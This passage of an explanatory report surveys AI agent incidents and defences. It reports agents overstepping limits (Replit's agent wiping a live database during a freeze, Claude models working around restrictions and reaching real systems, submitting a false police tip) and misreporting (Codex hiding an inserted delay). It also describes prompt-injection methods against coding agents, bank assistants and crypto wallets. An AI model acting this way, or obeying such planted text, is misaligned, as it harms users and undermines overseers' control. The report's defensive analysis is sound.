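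### Coding agents that ran strangers' programs

MS-Agent and CrewAI had specific flaws that a vendor could fix. An agent can also run an attacker's program when all its software works as designed, because the command is one programmers use every day.

NVIDIA's red team demonstrated an attack on an AI agent at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 and described it that October in *From Assistant to Adversary*. The researchers set up a fictitious data-analysis library on GitHub, posed as an outside contributor, and filed a false bug report containing a command that would supposedly reproduce the fault. Anthropic's demonstration agent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots, ran the command when a user asked for help with open problems, and the researchers gained remote control of the machine. Anthropic had released the agent with a warning about prompt injection and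 advice to use it only in an isolated environment.

Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in agent, did better at first. It warned the user that the command would download and run remote code, and refused to run it. The researchers then moved the harmful code into a software package and proposed adding the package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review proposed changes, it installed the package to test it. The installation ran the researchers' code, which gave them control of the user's computer.

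The test assumed the user had turned on Cursor's auto-run feature, which lets it run commands without asking. Cursor's built-in instructions also encouraged it to read bug reports and proposed changes, which anyone can write on a public project. NVIDIA notes that business customers can turn auto-run off or limit it to approved commands, and that Cursor also offers agents that run in isolated containers on its cloud servers.

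Cursor's first refusal shows that its safeguards could detect an obviously dangerous command. The command that did the damage was an ordinary package installation, which a denylist would have been unlikely to block. Even an allowlist may not help, because coding agents usually need permission to install packages and run tests, and both can execute whatever code a stranger has put in the project. In its July 2026 account of six months of testing agents, NVIDIA said this kind of misdirection was still "extremely effective". The team found the newest models harder to manipulate but could subvert nearly all of them given enough time and expertise. It gave no success rates, so its account doesn't show how much harder they have become to manipulate.

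On July 8, 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, published an attack it named "Friendly Fire". Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested standard Linux installations of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on checking other people's code for security problems, a job that companies increasingly give agents. Both agents were in modes where commands that an AI classifier labels as safe run automatically and the user decides only on the rest.

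The researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. The files included a program standing in for an attacker's malware and documentation that made running it look like part of the project's routine security checks. When the researchers asked the agent to perform security testing on the library, it ran the program without asking the user.

The attack worked on Claude Code with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but ran it anyway. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.5 found the prompt injections in the library's code when the researchers asked directly whether it contained any.

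Claude Code catches cruder attempts. The maintainer of the testing library jqwik had added an instruction telling agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, though some other agents did not. As with Cursor, planted text worked when it fitted the user's request.

Milanov and Khlaaf repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but published no success rate. They stopped once their program had run, without trying to take over the rest of the machine. The Hacker News (2026) noted that nobody had reported criminals using the attack, that the command ran on the computer without a sandbox, and that users had to choose the automatic modes. That last condition became less reassuring in August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. The tests predate that change, so they don't show how the current version would respond.

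AI Now told both companies about its findings, although the attack falls outside their policies for reporting security flaws. Neither company had replied to a request for comment, and there was no patch, when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Milanov and Khlaaf don't expect a patch to solve the problem, because they attribute it to the way language models handle text.

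They therefore argue that organisations with safety-critical operations should not let any agent read untrusted data if it can run code or reach sensitive systems. They doubt that human approval would help much, since people who approve one command after another stop paying attention. They also doubt sandboxes, citing published flaws that let code escape from Claude Code's sandbox.

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that training can't remove the weakness but disputes the conclusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, he blames a common setup that gives one process untrusted data, a command line and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He thinks agents can still do defensive work if developers separate those three things. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because it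 tested only the setup that both sides consider unsafe. AI Now bases its case against sandboxes on other people's findings, and a flaw in one sandbox doesn't show that sandboxes fail to reduce the harm.

### Files that run later

An agent that can only edit files can still cause a command to run. For example, the zsh shell runs the commands in a file called `.zshrc` each time the user opens a terminal window. If the agent adds a command to that file, zsh will run it the next time the user opens a window.

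Coding agents have introduced more files of this kind. In its January 2026 guidance, NVIDIA lists hooks, which are commands that an agent's software runs automatically at certain moments, such as when the user submits a request. The configuration for an MCP server on the user's machine contains the command that starts the server. Both kinds of command often run outside the sandbox that contains the agent's shell tool, so the agent may be able to escape the sandbox just by editing a text file. A harmful hook in a shared project can also affect everyone who downloads a copy.

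Vendors have treated many of these cases as flaws. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it loads certain configuration files from it, and that Anthropic had issued three patches in about six months for attacks that used such files. The trust question offers limited protection, as the security company Adversa had shown in May that a malicious project needed only one click to run code through Claude Code, Cursor and two other agents.

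Some files that steer an agent contain no commands. A project's AGENTS.md file, for example, gives coding agents instructions in ordinary English, such as which naming conventions to follow. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) describes a test of what happens when an attacker controls this file. NVIDIA built a small program that relied on a malicious library it had also written. When Codex built the program, the library ran and wrote a new AGENTS.md file. The user had asked Codex to change a greeting, but Codex instead inserted a five-minute delay into the program and didn't mention it in its summary of the change.

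NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On August 19 OpenAI replied that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a malicious library, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, because the attacker's code was already running before the agent did anything wrong. But the agent turned the attacker's temporary access to an isolated workspace into a proposed change to the user's program, with a description that could mislead whoever reviewed it.

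Later work weakens OpenAI's argument. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026), published with the company Backslash Security, describes a simpler attack that doesn't require a malicious library to run first. The attacker puts a harmful instruction in the AGENTS.md file of a public project and waits for a victim to download the project. Waizman found that when Codex ran in a mode meant for unattended use, it carried out such instructions before starting on the user's request.

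Agents often run unattended in automated systems that build and test software, where nobody is present to decide what the agent should trust. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Codex that could run code, steal credentials or tamper with software that other people later install. According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, all three companies released mitigations. Google gave the flaw in its agent the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how the agent decides what to trust when it runs unattended.

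## Harmful actions without an attacker

An agent can do serious damage even if nobody has planted anything in the text it reads. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove old contacts from its customer database. The task could go wrong in four ways:

- The agent has a wrong belief about the state of the system, meaning that its output takes something false to be true. It treats the live database as a test copy, for example, and empties it.
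- The request is ambiguous. The user meant people who have left their jobs, but the agent removes everyone the company hasn't dealt with lately.
- The agent's permissions are wider than the task. Its login also covers invoices, so a badly written command deletes those too.
- The agent pursues the goal past a restriction. The database refuses the deletion, and the agent finds another login that works.

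Real incidents often combine these causes. Wide permissions rarely start the trouble, but they determine how far it can spread.

### The Replit deletion

In the best-known case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary English. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

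Most of what is publicly known comes from posts on X by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked" and run the command without permission. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't bring the data back. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

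The empty results may well have given the agent a wrong belief about the database. But the model's explanation is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model generated it after the event, in answer to an angry user, and was wrong about the rollback. The permissions are easier to judge. The agent had access to the live database, and the freeze was only text in its context window, with no software to enforce it.

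Masad wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an application would not touch its live data. Masad pointed out that users could restore a whole project from a backup with one click. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent could not change code, and an update to make the agent consult Replit's documentation, a step that might have prevented the wrong answer about the rollback. The separation and the planning mode both work even if the model does not follow the user's instructions.

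An agent with broad permissions can also respond to a small request with a large action when no rule forbids it. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), describes a case where someone asked a model to end one evaluation and it ended everyone's. A tool that could stop only the user's own jobs would have prevented this.

### Security tests that reached real systems

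Sometimes the people who set up a task give the agent a false belief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model attacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

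The model's task in these tests was to break into systems, and its only error was attacking the wrong target. An instruction not to attack anything outside the simulation would have done little good if the model treated everything as simulated, as the testers had told it. Disconnecting the network would have worked either way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

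The rate of nine in 43, about 21%, doesn't apply to everyday use, because the task called for hacking and the testers had switched off the safeguards against it that Anthropic includes in its generally released models. The same was true of the four earlier incidents.

### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on October 9 and involved more ordinary work. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the company found the cases. The company began in July by reviewing transcripts of security tests in which the model should have had no internet access. It then added runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that need a connection because they grade Claude on real-world tasks. After finding nothing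 else as serious as the earlier break-ins, it searched for milder cases. By October it was still reviewing a larger set of transcripts, including its own staff's use of Claude.

Anthropic sorts the actions into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that should have required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic mentions only the briefing.)

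Most of these cases fall under the fourth cause. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. At least one case came from everyday research. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project.

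The false tip itself had a different cause, a gap in the instructions. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model was told not to sign in, open accounts, give personal details, buy things or send anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that the instructions did not ban submitting forms. On July 18 the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the police department's form to report seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page did not describe a perpetrator. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. A person would probably have seen that a made-up murder tip does harm, but the model had to make that judgement without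 an instruction to guide it.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. It shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. The police say the company told them on October 7, while a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8. The police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators, and there was no sign that anyone had breached the department's systems.

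Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that although their own safeguards had limited the impact, this did not make the incident less serious. Their criticism is reasonable. The tip did little harm because a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control happened to catch it, and nobody at the company knew about the problem for ten weeks.

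### What the incident counts include

Nobody has published a count that shows how often agents take unintended actions in ordinary use. Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, as Rijo points out. The broadest public list is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collected the incidents for a risk report covering February and March 2026 and adds new ones as it finds them. The list holds 44. The published figures measure quite different things:

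| Figure | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 44 incidents (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*) | Cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intention | Accidents, and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour |
| 4 incidents (Anthropic, September 2026) | Unauthorised access to real systems during one partner's security tests | The AISI runs, and the milder actions that Anthropic reported in October |
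| 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, on AISI's test) | Actions beyond the scope of one security test that affected real people or organisations | Every other task and model |

METR drew 18 of its 44 incidents from its own tests of models' abilities, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The large number from Anthropic may mean only that it publishes more about its models' failures than other companies do. The false police tip would probably not qualify for the list, because the model doesn't seem to have known that it was doing anything its user didn't want.

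In 25 of the 44 cases the agent also did something deceptive, and in five of those its steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases if someone had applied it. Such monitoring is hard to apply at scale. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs that had internet access, and the company found its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

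Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The reassuringly low rate of four cases in 481 million is meaningless, because Claude closely reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses.

Counts also depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. The same month, The Verge reported that Google's Gemini had got into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. According to Bot Mutiny, Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it, and says the model stopped each time. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they showed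 the need for independent verification.

### Filters, permissions and backups

A filter that looks for planted instructions would have found none in these cases. The Philadelphia page was a real police form, and the false statement about the simulation came from the testers. Training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't solve the problem either, because Lemkin's agent broke its own user's instruction even though no outside text conflicted with it.

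Software that checks each proposed action has a better chance of preventing harm, because it examines what the agent is about to do as well as what it has read. Anthropic built tooling of this general sort, and in the company's tests it blocked every case from its October report. That is a modest test, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A checker can also make the same mistake as the agent. If both read that a network is simulated, the checker may approve an attack on a real one.

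Narrow permissions and backups don't depend on finding out why an action is wrong. Take the customer database again, and compare two ways of removing old contacts:

```sql
-- Erases the rows
DELETE FROM contacts WHERE last_seen < '2024-01-01';

-- Marks the rows as deleted but keeps them
UPDATE contacts SET deleted_at = now() WHERE last_seen < '2024-01-01';
```

If the application ignores rows with a date in `deleted_at`, the contacts disappear from view after either command, but after the second, someone can restore them by clearing that date. The database's administrator can also give the agent a login that can read contacts and change `deleted_at`, but can't delete rows or touch any other table. An agent that misunderstands "old" or mistakes the live database for a test copy can then hide every contact, but it can't destroy any. This protection fails if the agent can find a more powerful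 login, so passwords and keys for other accounts have to stay out of its reach.

Backups can reverse mistakes that the agent's permissions allow, as long as the agent can't delete or overwrite the backups. They become less useful with age, because restoring an old copy discards the legitimate changes made since. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent's unexpected action inside a bank's systems may be hard to spot at the time, and that the problems can compound as the agent keeps working.

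Restoring a backup doesn't undo a message that someone else has received. Anthropic could restore its test environment, but it couldn't withdraw the tip from the police department's records. For such actions, the developer has to put the reversible step before the agent's text leaves the system, for example by having the agent save a draft that a person sends. A browser tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip, but it couldn't book a flight.

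## How agents with access to accounts can lose money

If an agent pays the wrong person, the bank customer can't restore the old balance from a backup, as a company can with a deleted database. Getting the money back depends on the payment system and often on the recipient's cooperation. How much an agent can lose therefore depends on what its access allows it to pay and on whether anyone can reverse the payment.

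### Forms of access

People give agents access to money in five main ways.

| Form of access | What the agent can see | What it can move | How the access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's password | Everything the customer sees after logging in | Anything the customer can move online, unless the bank asks for a further check | The customer changes the password and closes open sessions |
| Read-only data connection | Balances and transactions in the linked accounts | Nothing | The customer disconnects it through the bank or the company that runs the connection |
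| Card or payment token with limits | Little beyond its own purchases | Money up to the limit | The customer cancels the card or token |
| Crypto wallet | The wallet's balance and history, which are usually public anyway | Everything in the wallet, unless a wallet service sets limits | The owner cancels the agent's access to the service, or moves the funds if the agent had the key |
| Assistant built by the bank | Whatever the bank passes to it | Whatever the bank has built it to move | The customer stops using it, but only the bank can narrow its access |

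A password gives the broadest access of these because it can't be limited to certain actions. A customer may want an agent only to check the balance, but the same password opens the pages for making transfers and changing a phone number. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that agents the banks had not vetted were getting into customers' accounts in the United States. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026), some customers had given the agents their passwords. Some agents also appeared to go beyond their instructions, although EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. Many banks ask for a code from the customer's phone before paying someone new. That can stop an agent that has only the password, but not one that can also read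 the customer's messages.

The budgeting assistant with its single tool, `list_transactions`, has a read-only connection. This restriction is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Bankr, which provides crypto wallets for agents, removes every tool that can change anything when a developer uses a read-only key, according to its *Safety & Access Control*. The agent can still look up balances and prices, but a planted instruction can't make it call a transfer tool because it doesn't have one. Read-only access still exposes private information, and disconnecting the agent doesn't delete what it has already copied.

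A card with a limit separates the agent's spending money from the rest of the account. If a user gives an agent a prepaid card with $100 on it, the agent can still waste the $100 by buying the wrong thing or buying from a fraudster, but it can't touch the user's savings or find out how large they are.

Crypto wallets vary more than the other forms of account access. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can spend the money in it. Developers sometimes give this key to the agent itself. Base, a blockchain network, warns in its documentation that any system with access to the agent's prompt history could then extract the key, and that a compromised key means the permanent loss of everything in the wallet. Nobody can cancel a private key, so an owner whose key has leaked has to move the funds to a new wallet before a thief does. A wallet service avoids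 giving the agent the key by keeping it and accepting requests from the agent, so the owner can cut the agent off without moving the money. Bankr's customers, for example, can block all outgoing transactions with one setting, according to Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*.

Customers don't hand over any credentials to an assistant built by their bank, because it is already inside the bank's app. The Dutch online bank bunq has had one, called Finn, since about 2023, and bunq (2025) reported that it had answered millions of customers' queries. The bank decides which records Finn reads and what it can do, so it can easily fix the assistant for everyone at once, but a single flaw also affects every customer who uses it.

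### Payment references that reached a bank's assistant

J. Marsh's thank-you note reached the budgeting assistant because he had paid the user 30.00. The security company Blue41 showed that a stranger could attack bunq's customers the same way by sending them two cents.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they sent a transfer of €0.02 with instructions planted in the payment description. When the account holder asked Bunq's assistant for recent transactions, it fetched the description along with the other records, followed the instructions, and showed the account holder a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

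The message appeared inside the bank's own app, where a cautious customer would go to check whether an email was genuine. It could also mention real payments, because the assistant had just read them. An email making the same request would have to get past a spam filter and the customer's suspicion.

The demonstration did not move any of the victim's money. To steal money, an attacker would have had to get the customer to believe the message and hand over login details, then get past the bank's other checks. Blue41 confirmed that bunq had fixed the flaw before it published the case on April 29, 2026.

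Removing an assistant's payment tools doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the attacker relies on the customer to take the harmful step. Vissers and Van hamme explain that bunq's existing filters also didn't stop it because the planted text, read by itself, looked much like an ordinary payment description.

Blue41 discussed several remedies with bunq, including restricting the links that the assistant can display and keeping payment descriptions out of the context window unless the customer's question requires them. Leaving out the descriptions keeps the attacker's text out of many conversations, but not when a customer asks what a payment was for. In a later version of the article that does not name the bank, Blue41 adds that an assistant should not freely ask for login details. Ordinary software can enforce this rule even when the model has followed planted text. Blue41 also recommends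 monitoring how assistants behave, which is the service it sells.

A second bank had a more conventional flaw, in the way its website displayed the assistant's answers. Web pages mix text with code, much as shell commands do. A website that shows text from elsewhere has to encode certain characters so that the browser will display them instead of interpreting them. In this harmless example, someone has put the HTML code for bold type into the name of a payee:

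```html
<!-- Not encoded: the browser shows "Acme" in bold -->
<p>New payee: <b>Acme</b></p>

<!-- Encoded: the browser shows the characters <b>Acme</b> -->
<p>New payee: &lt;b&gt;Acme&lt;/b&gt;</p>
```

HTML can contain programs, so if a website fails to encode text that an outsider controls, the outsider can run a program in a customer's browser. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting.

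Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes such a flaw at the bank where the security firm has its business account. The bank's assistant could add payees, and the website did not reliably encode their names when it displayed the assistant's replies. A program hidden in a name would therefore run in the customer's logged-in session and could send requests to the bank as if from the customer. The researchers' program only looked up the account holder's email address and sent it to an outside server. They wrote that multi-factor authentication, such as a code from a phone, would have been the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. They did not try to move money, so it is unknown how well multi-factor authentication would have prevented theft.

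Researchers demonstrated two ways for an attacker to get planted instructions to a bank's assistant. In one, the customer uploaded an invoice containing the instructions and asked the assistant to add the sender as a payee. In the other, the instructions arrived in the references of two one-cent transfers. European payment references exclude some characters that HTML needs, which would normally protect a bank's website, but this protection failed because a language model can rewrite the text it reads. The evidence for the second route is weaker because the researchers repeated some of the planted instructions in their own request to the assistant. They did this to avoid sending a long series of test payments to a live bank.

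Positive Security reported the flaw on July 13, 2026. The bank first misclassified it as a problem that could not be used against other customers, then fixed it two days after the report. The assistant's replies now seem to always be encoded. Encoding stops the browser from running code in a reply, whatever the model writes, but does not prevent a payment reference from influencing its wording, which was the flaw at bunq.

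### A wrong action or a wrong amount

Neither bank's customers lost money in these tests, but an agent that can make payments can lose its user's money without deceiving the user first. Planted text can change what the agent pays in two different ways. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a simulated bank.

In one example, a user asks the agent to check that a refund has arrived and then transfer the same amount to a savings account. The agent's data contains a planted instruction to pay a bill, so the agent calls `pay_bill` instead of `transfer_money`.

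In another, a user asks the agent to split the cost of a team dinner by sending a colleague half the total. The planted text pretends to correct the total. The agent makes a transfer, as the user wanted, and sends it to the right colleague, but the amount is false. Suppose the dinner cost 120.00 and the false correction raises it to 1,200.00. These are the calls with and without the attack:

```json
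{"name": "transfer_money",
 "arguments": {"to": "colleague", "amount": 60.00}}

{"name": "transfer_money",
 "arguments": {"to": "colleague", "amount": 600.00}}
```

A program that checks only which tools the task requires would block the bill payment but allow both transfers. Wang, Li and colleagues tested existing defences with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The best defence stopped almost all wrong actions but did little against false amounts.

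A check on the amount needs a trustworthy figure to compare it with. In the dinner example, the bank's record of the card payment provides one, in an amount field that outsiders can't edit. Ordinary code could read that field, divide it by two and fill in the transfer, so that the model never handles the number. The same approach works for a related example in the paper, where the user wants to make a transfer only if the balance exceeds $5,000. The bank's field shows $100, but a planted description contradicts it. The approach doesn't work for an invoice, because the only statement of the total may come from the person asking for the money.

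Planted text can also change the payee. In another example, a user wants to send a rebate to the client who made the largest payment, and false text names someone else. This is usually worse than a false amount, because a stranger who receives the whole payment has every reason to keep it. A colleague who is overpaid for a dinner will probably return the difference, and an attacker gains nothing from the overpayment unless the colleague is involved. A wrong payee may also be harder to notice. Most people approving the transfer would question 600.00 for half a dinner, but few would notice one changed digit in an account number.

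An agent can send far too much money even when no one is attacking it. In February 2026, a stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent built by an OpenAI employee, for 4 SOL, an amount of cryptocurrency worth about $320. The agent sent the stranger all of its roughly 52 million tokens of another cryptocurrency. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives their value as about $450,000, based on the operator's estimate, or about 1,400 times the amount requested. Other estimates are as low as $250,000.

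*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) attributes the overpayment to a token amount in the wrong unit. The researchers tested such explanations by rebuilding reported incidents offline with invented data, then running current models on each incident and on a control version without the suspected cause. None of the five current models they tested repeated Lobstar Wilde's mistake, and only an older and much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, made the overpayment. GPT-5.6-luna, one of the five, got all 60 further attempts right, although by the researchers' statistical method that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

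The study's wider collection suggests that ordinary mistakes cause more reported damage than attacks. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test, 62 had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections. But of the 199 incidents that qualified for the study, which include researchers' demonstrations, only ten involved payments or trading, so these figures are better evidence about deleted files than about stolen funds.

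### The Grok transfer

One of the few real thefts by prompt injection happened on the social network X on May 4, 2026. Bankrbot, an agent that Bankr runs there to carry out payment requests, announced that it had sent 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot. John notes in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* that the transaction is recorded on the public Base blockchain, so there is no doubt that the tokens left the wallet.

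Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet. Grok could spend from the wallet by writing a post on X, without a payment tool.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X. An attacker sent Grok a message containing a disguised payment instruction. Grok's public reply repeated the instruction in plain English and addressed it to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. Bankr confirmed that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr".

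Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token that reportedly widened its power to make transfers. Most accounts say the attacker had sent it as a gift, but CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker found it there. The exact wording of the original message is also uncertain because the attacker deleted it. CryptoSlate could not review it, and John reports that nobody has recovered it.

This is a confused deputy problem, with two models in place of the compiler in the original example. Grok may have only decoded a stranger's text, which it does routinely. The harm came from Bankrbot, which could identify the account that posted the decoded text but not who had originated it.

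According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok so that one model could not pass injected instructions to the other. The developers dropped that block when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stricter one, and account owners can now turn off payments triggered by replies on X.

Published values for the transfer range from about $150,000 to $204,000. BeInCrypto and John both put it near $174,000 at the time, and CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. The $204,000 figure appears in *Infinite Loop#31*, a newsletter from the lending-software company FinBox, which doesn't explain where the figure comes from. The newsletter also describes the attack as a command hidden in a coding prompt, which doesn't match the other accounts. All the reports that give a number of tokens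 give the same one, so the dollar values may differ only because the writers used different token prices. The price would have to be about 17% higher for the transfer to be worth $204,000 instead of $174,000.

Most of the money came back. The attacker had quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, so the repayment reportedly arrived in other cryptocurrencies. 0xDeployer said 80% had been returned and Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. AMBCrypto reported estimates of 80% to 88% but cautioned that official statements had not fully verified the details. If the lower figure is right and the tokens were worth $174,000, the loss after recovery was about $35,000.

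Some reports describe the missing 20% as an informal reward for finding the flaw, but the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the case theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after members of the community had obtained his personal details. Neither Bankr nor the blockchain could force him to return the money, so a more careful thief could have kept everything.

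Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated this incident too, and again only Llama-3.1-8B repeated it. But replacing Grok with a newer model would not have fixed Bankrbot's rule of obeying whatever the account posted.

Bankr had a larger breach two weeks later. On May 19 it announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets, and it promised to reimburse all losses. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* quotes an early assessment by Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, who thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. He linked three addresses holding about $440,000 to the attacker, but that figure is not a confirmed total of customers' losses.

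### Websites that ask agents to pay

The Grok attacker targeted one particular wallet. Criminals have also set traps for any agent that encounters them, though nobody has shown that these traps have made money from an agent.

The security company Zscaler found two such campaigns in mid-2026. In the first, described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, an attacker built a website with documentation for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords so that it would rank high in search results. The attacker used text hidden from human visitors to tell agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency. The attacker also had ten GitHub projects that linked to similar sites.

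A coding agent might well believe this, because many real services charge developers for a key, and an agent that hits an error during a task has a reason to look for what is missing. The price is also below almost any spending limit.

Zscaler tested the site on an agent that could browse the web and make payments. It ran the agent with 26 models, in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four of the 26 models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

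The campaign was real, but Zscaler's evidence does not show that any agent lost money to it. The payments to the attacker's crypto wallet were all larger than the price of the licence, so Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. The site also showed its payment page to human developers, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person.

The second campaign used a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. The site contained hidden instructions for AI models to recommend it as the official one. It included no request for money, but an agent could send its user to a page that steals from them, or use the page itself. Zscaler gave the same 26 models the site's content and asked which addresses they could trust. No model was fooled when the real DeBank site was among the pages. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 was fooled only when the fake appeared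 among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only when the fake appeared alone. The other models were not fooled in either version.

Later summaries have overstated these results. Zscaler itself writes of "measurable real-world impact", although it measured the impact in a sandbox. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an AI-written entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report does not support that claim.

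Models also resist some of these traps better than others. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku operated a crypto wallet. Both ignored a fake invoice that gave the attacker's address. But when the documentation they were reading listed a fake service for moving funds between blockchains, both proposed to deposit money in it. A check against a fixed list of permitted recipients blocked the deposits. The researchers had truthfully told the models that they were using a test network, which may have made them more or less careful than usual.

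### Which payments can be reversed

Cutting off an agent's access after a bad payment prevents further payments but does not recover the money already sent. How much the user can get back depends heavily on the payment method.

| Method | Can the payer get the money back? | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Often. The payer's bank can dispute the charge and recover the money from the merchant's bank. | Deadlines, and evidence from the merchant that the purchase was genuine |
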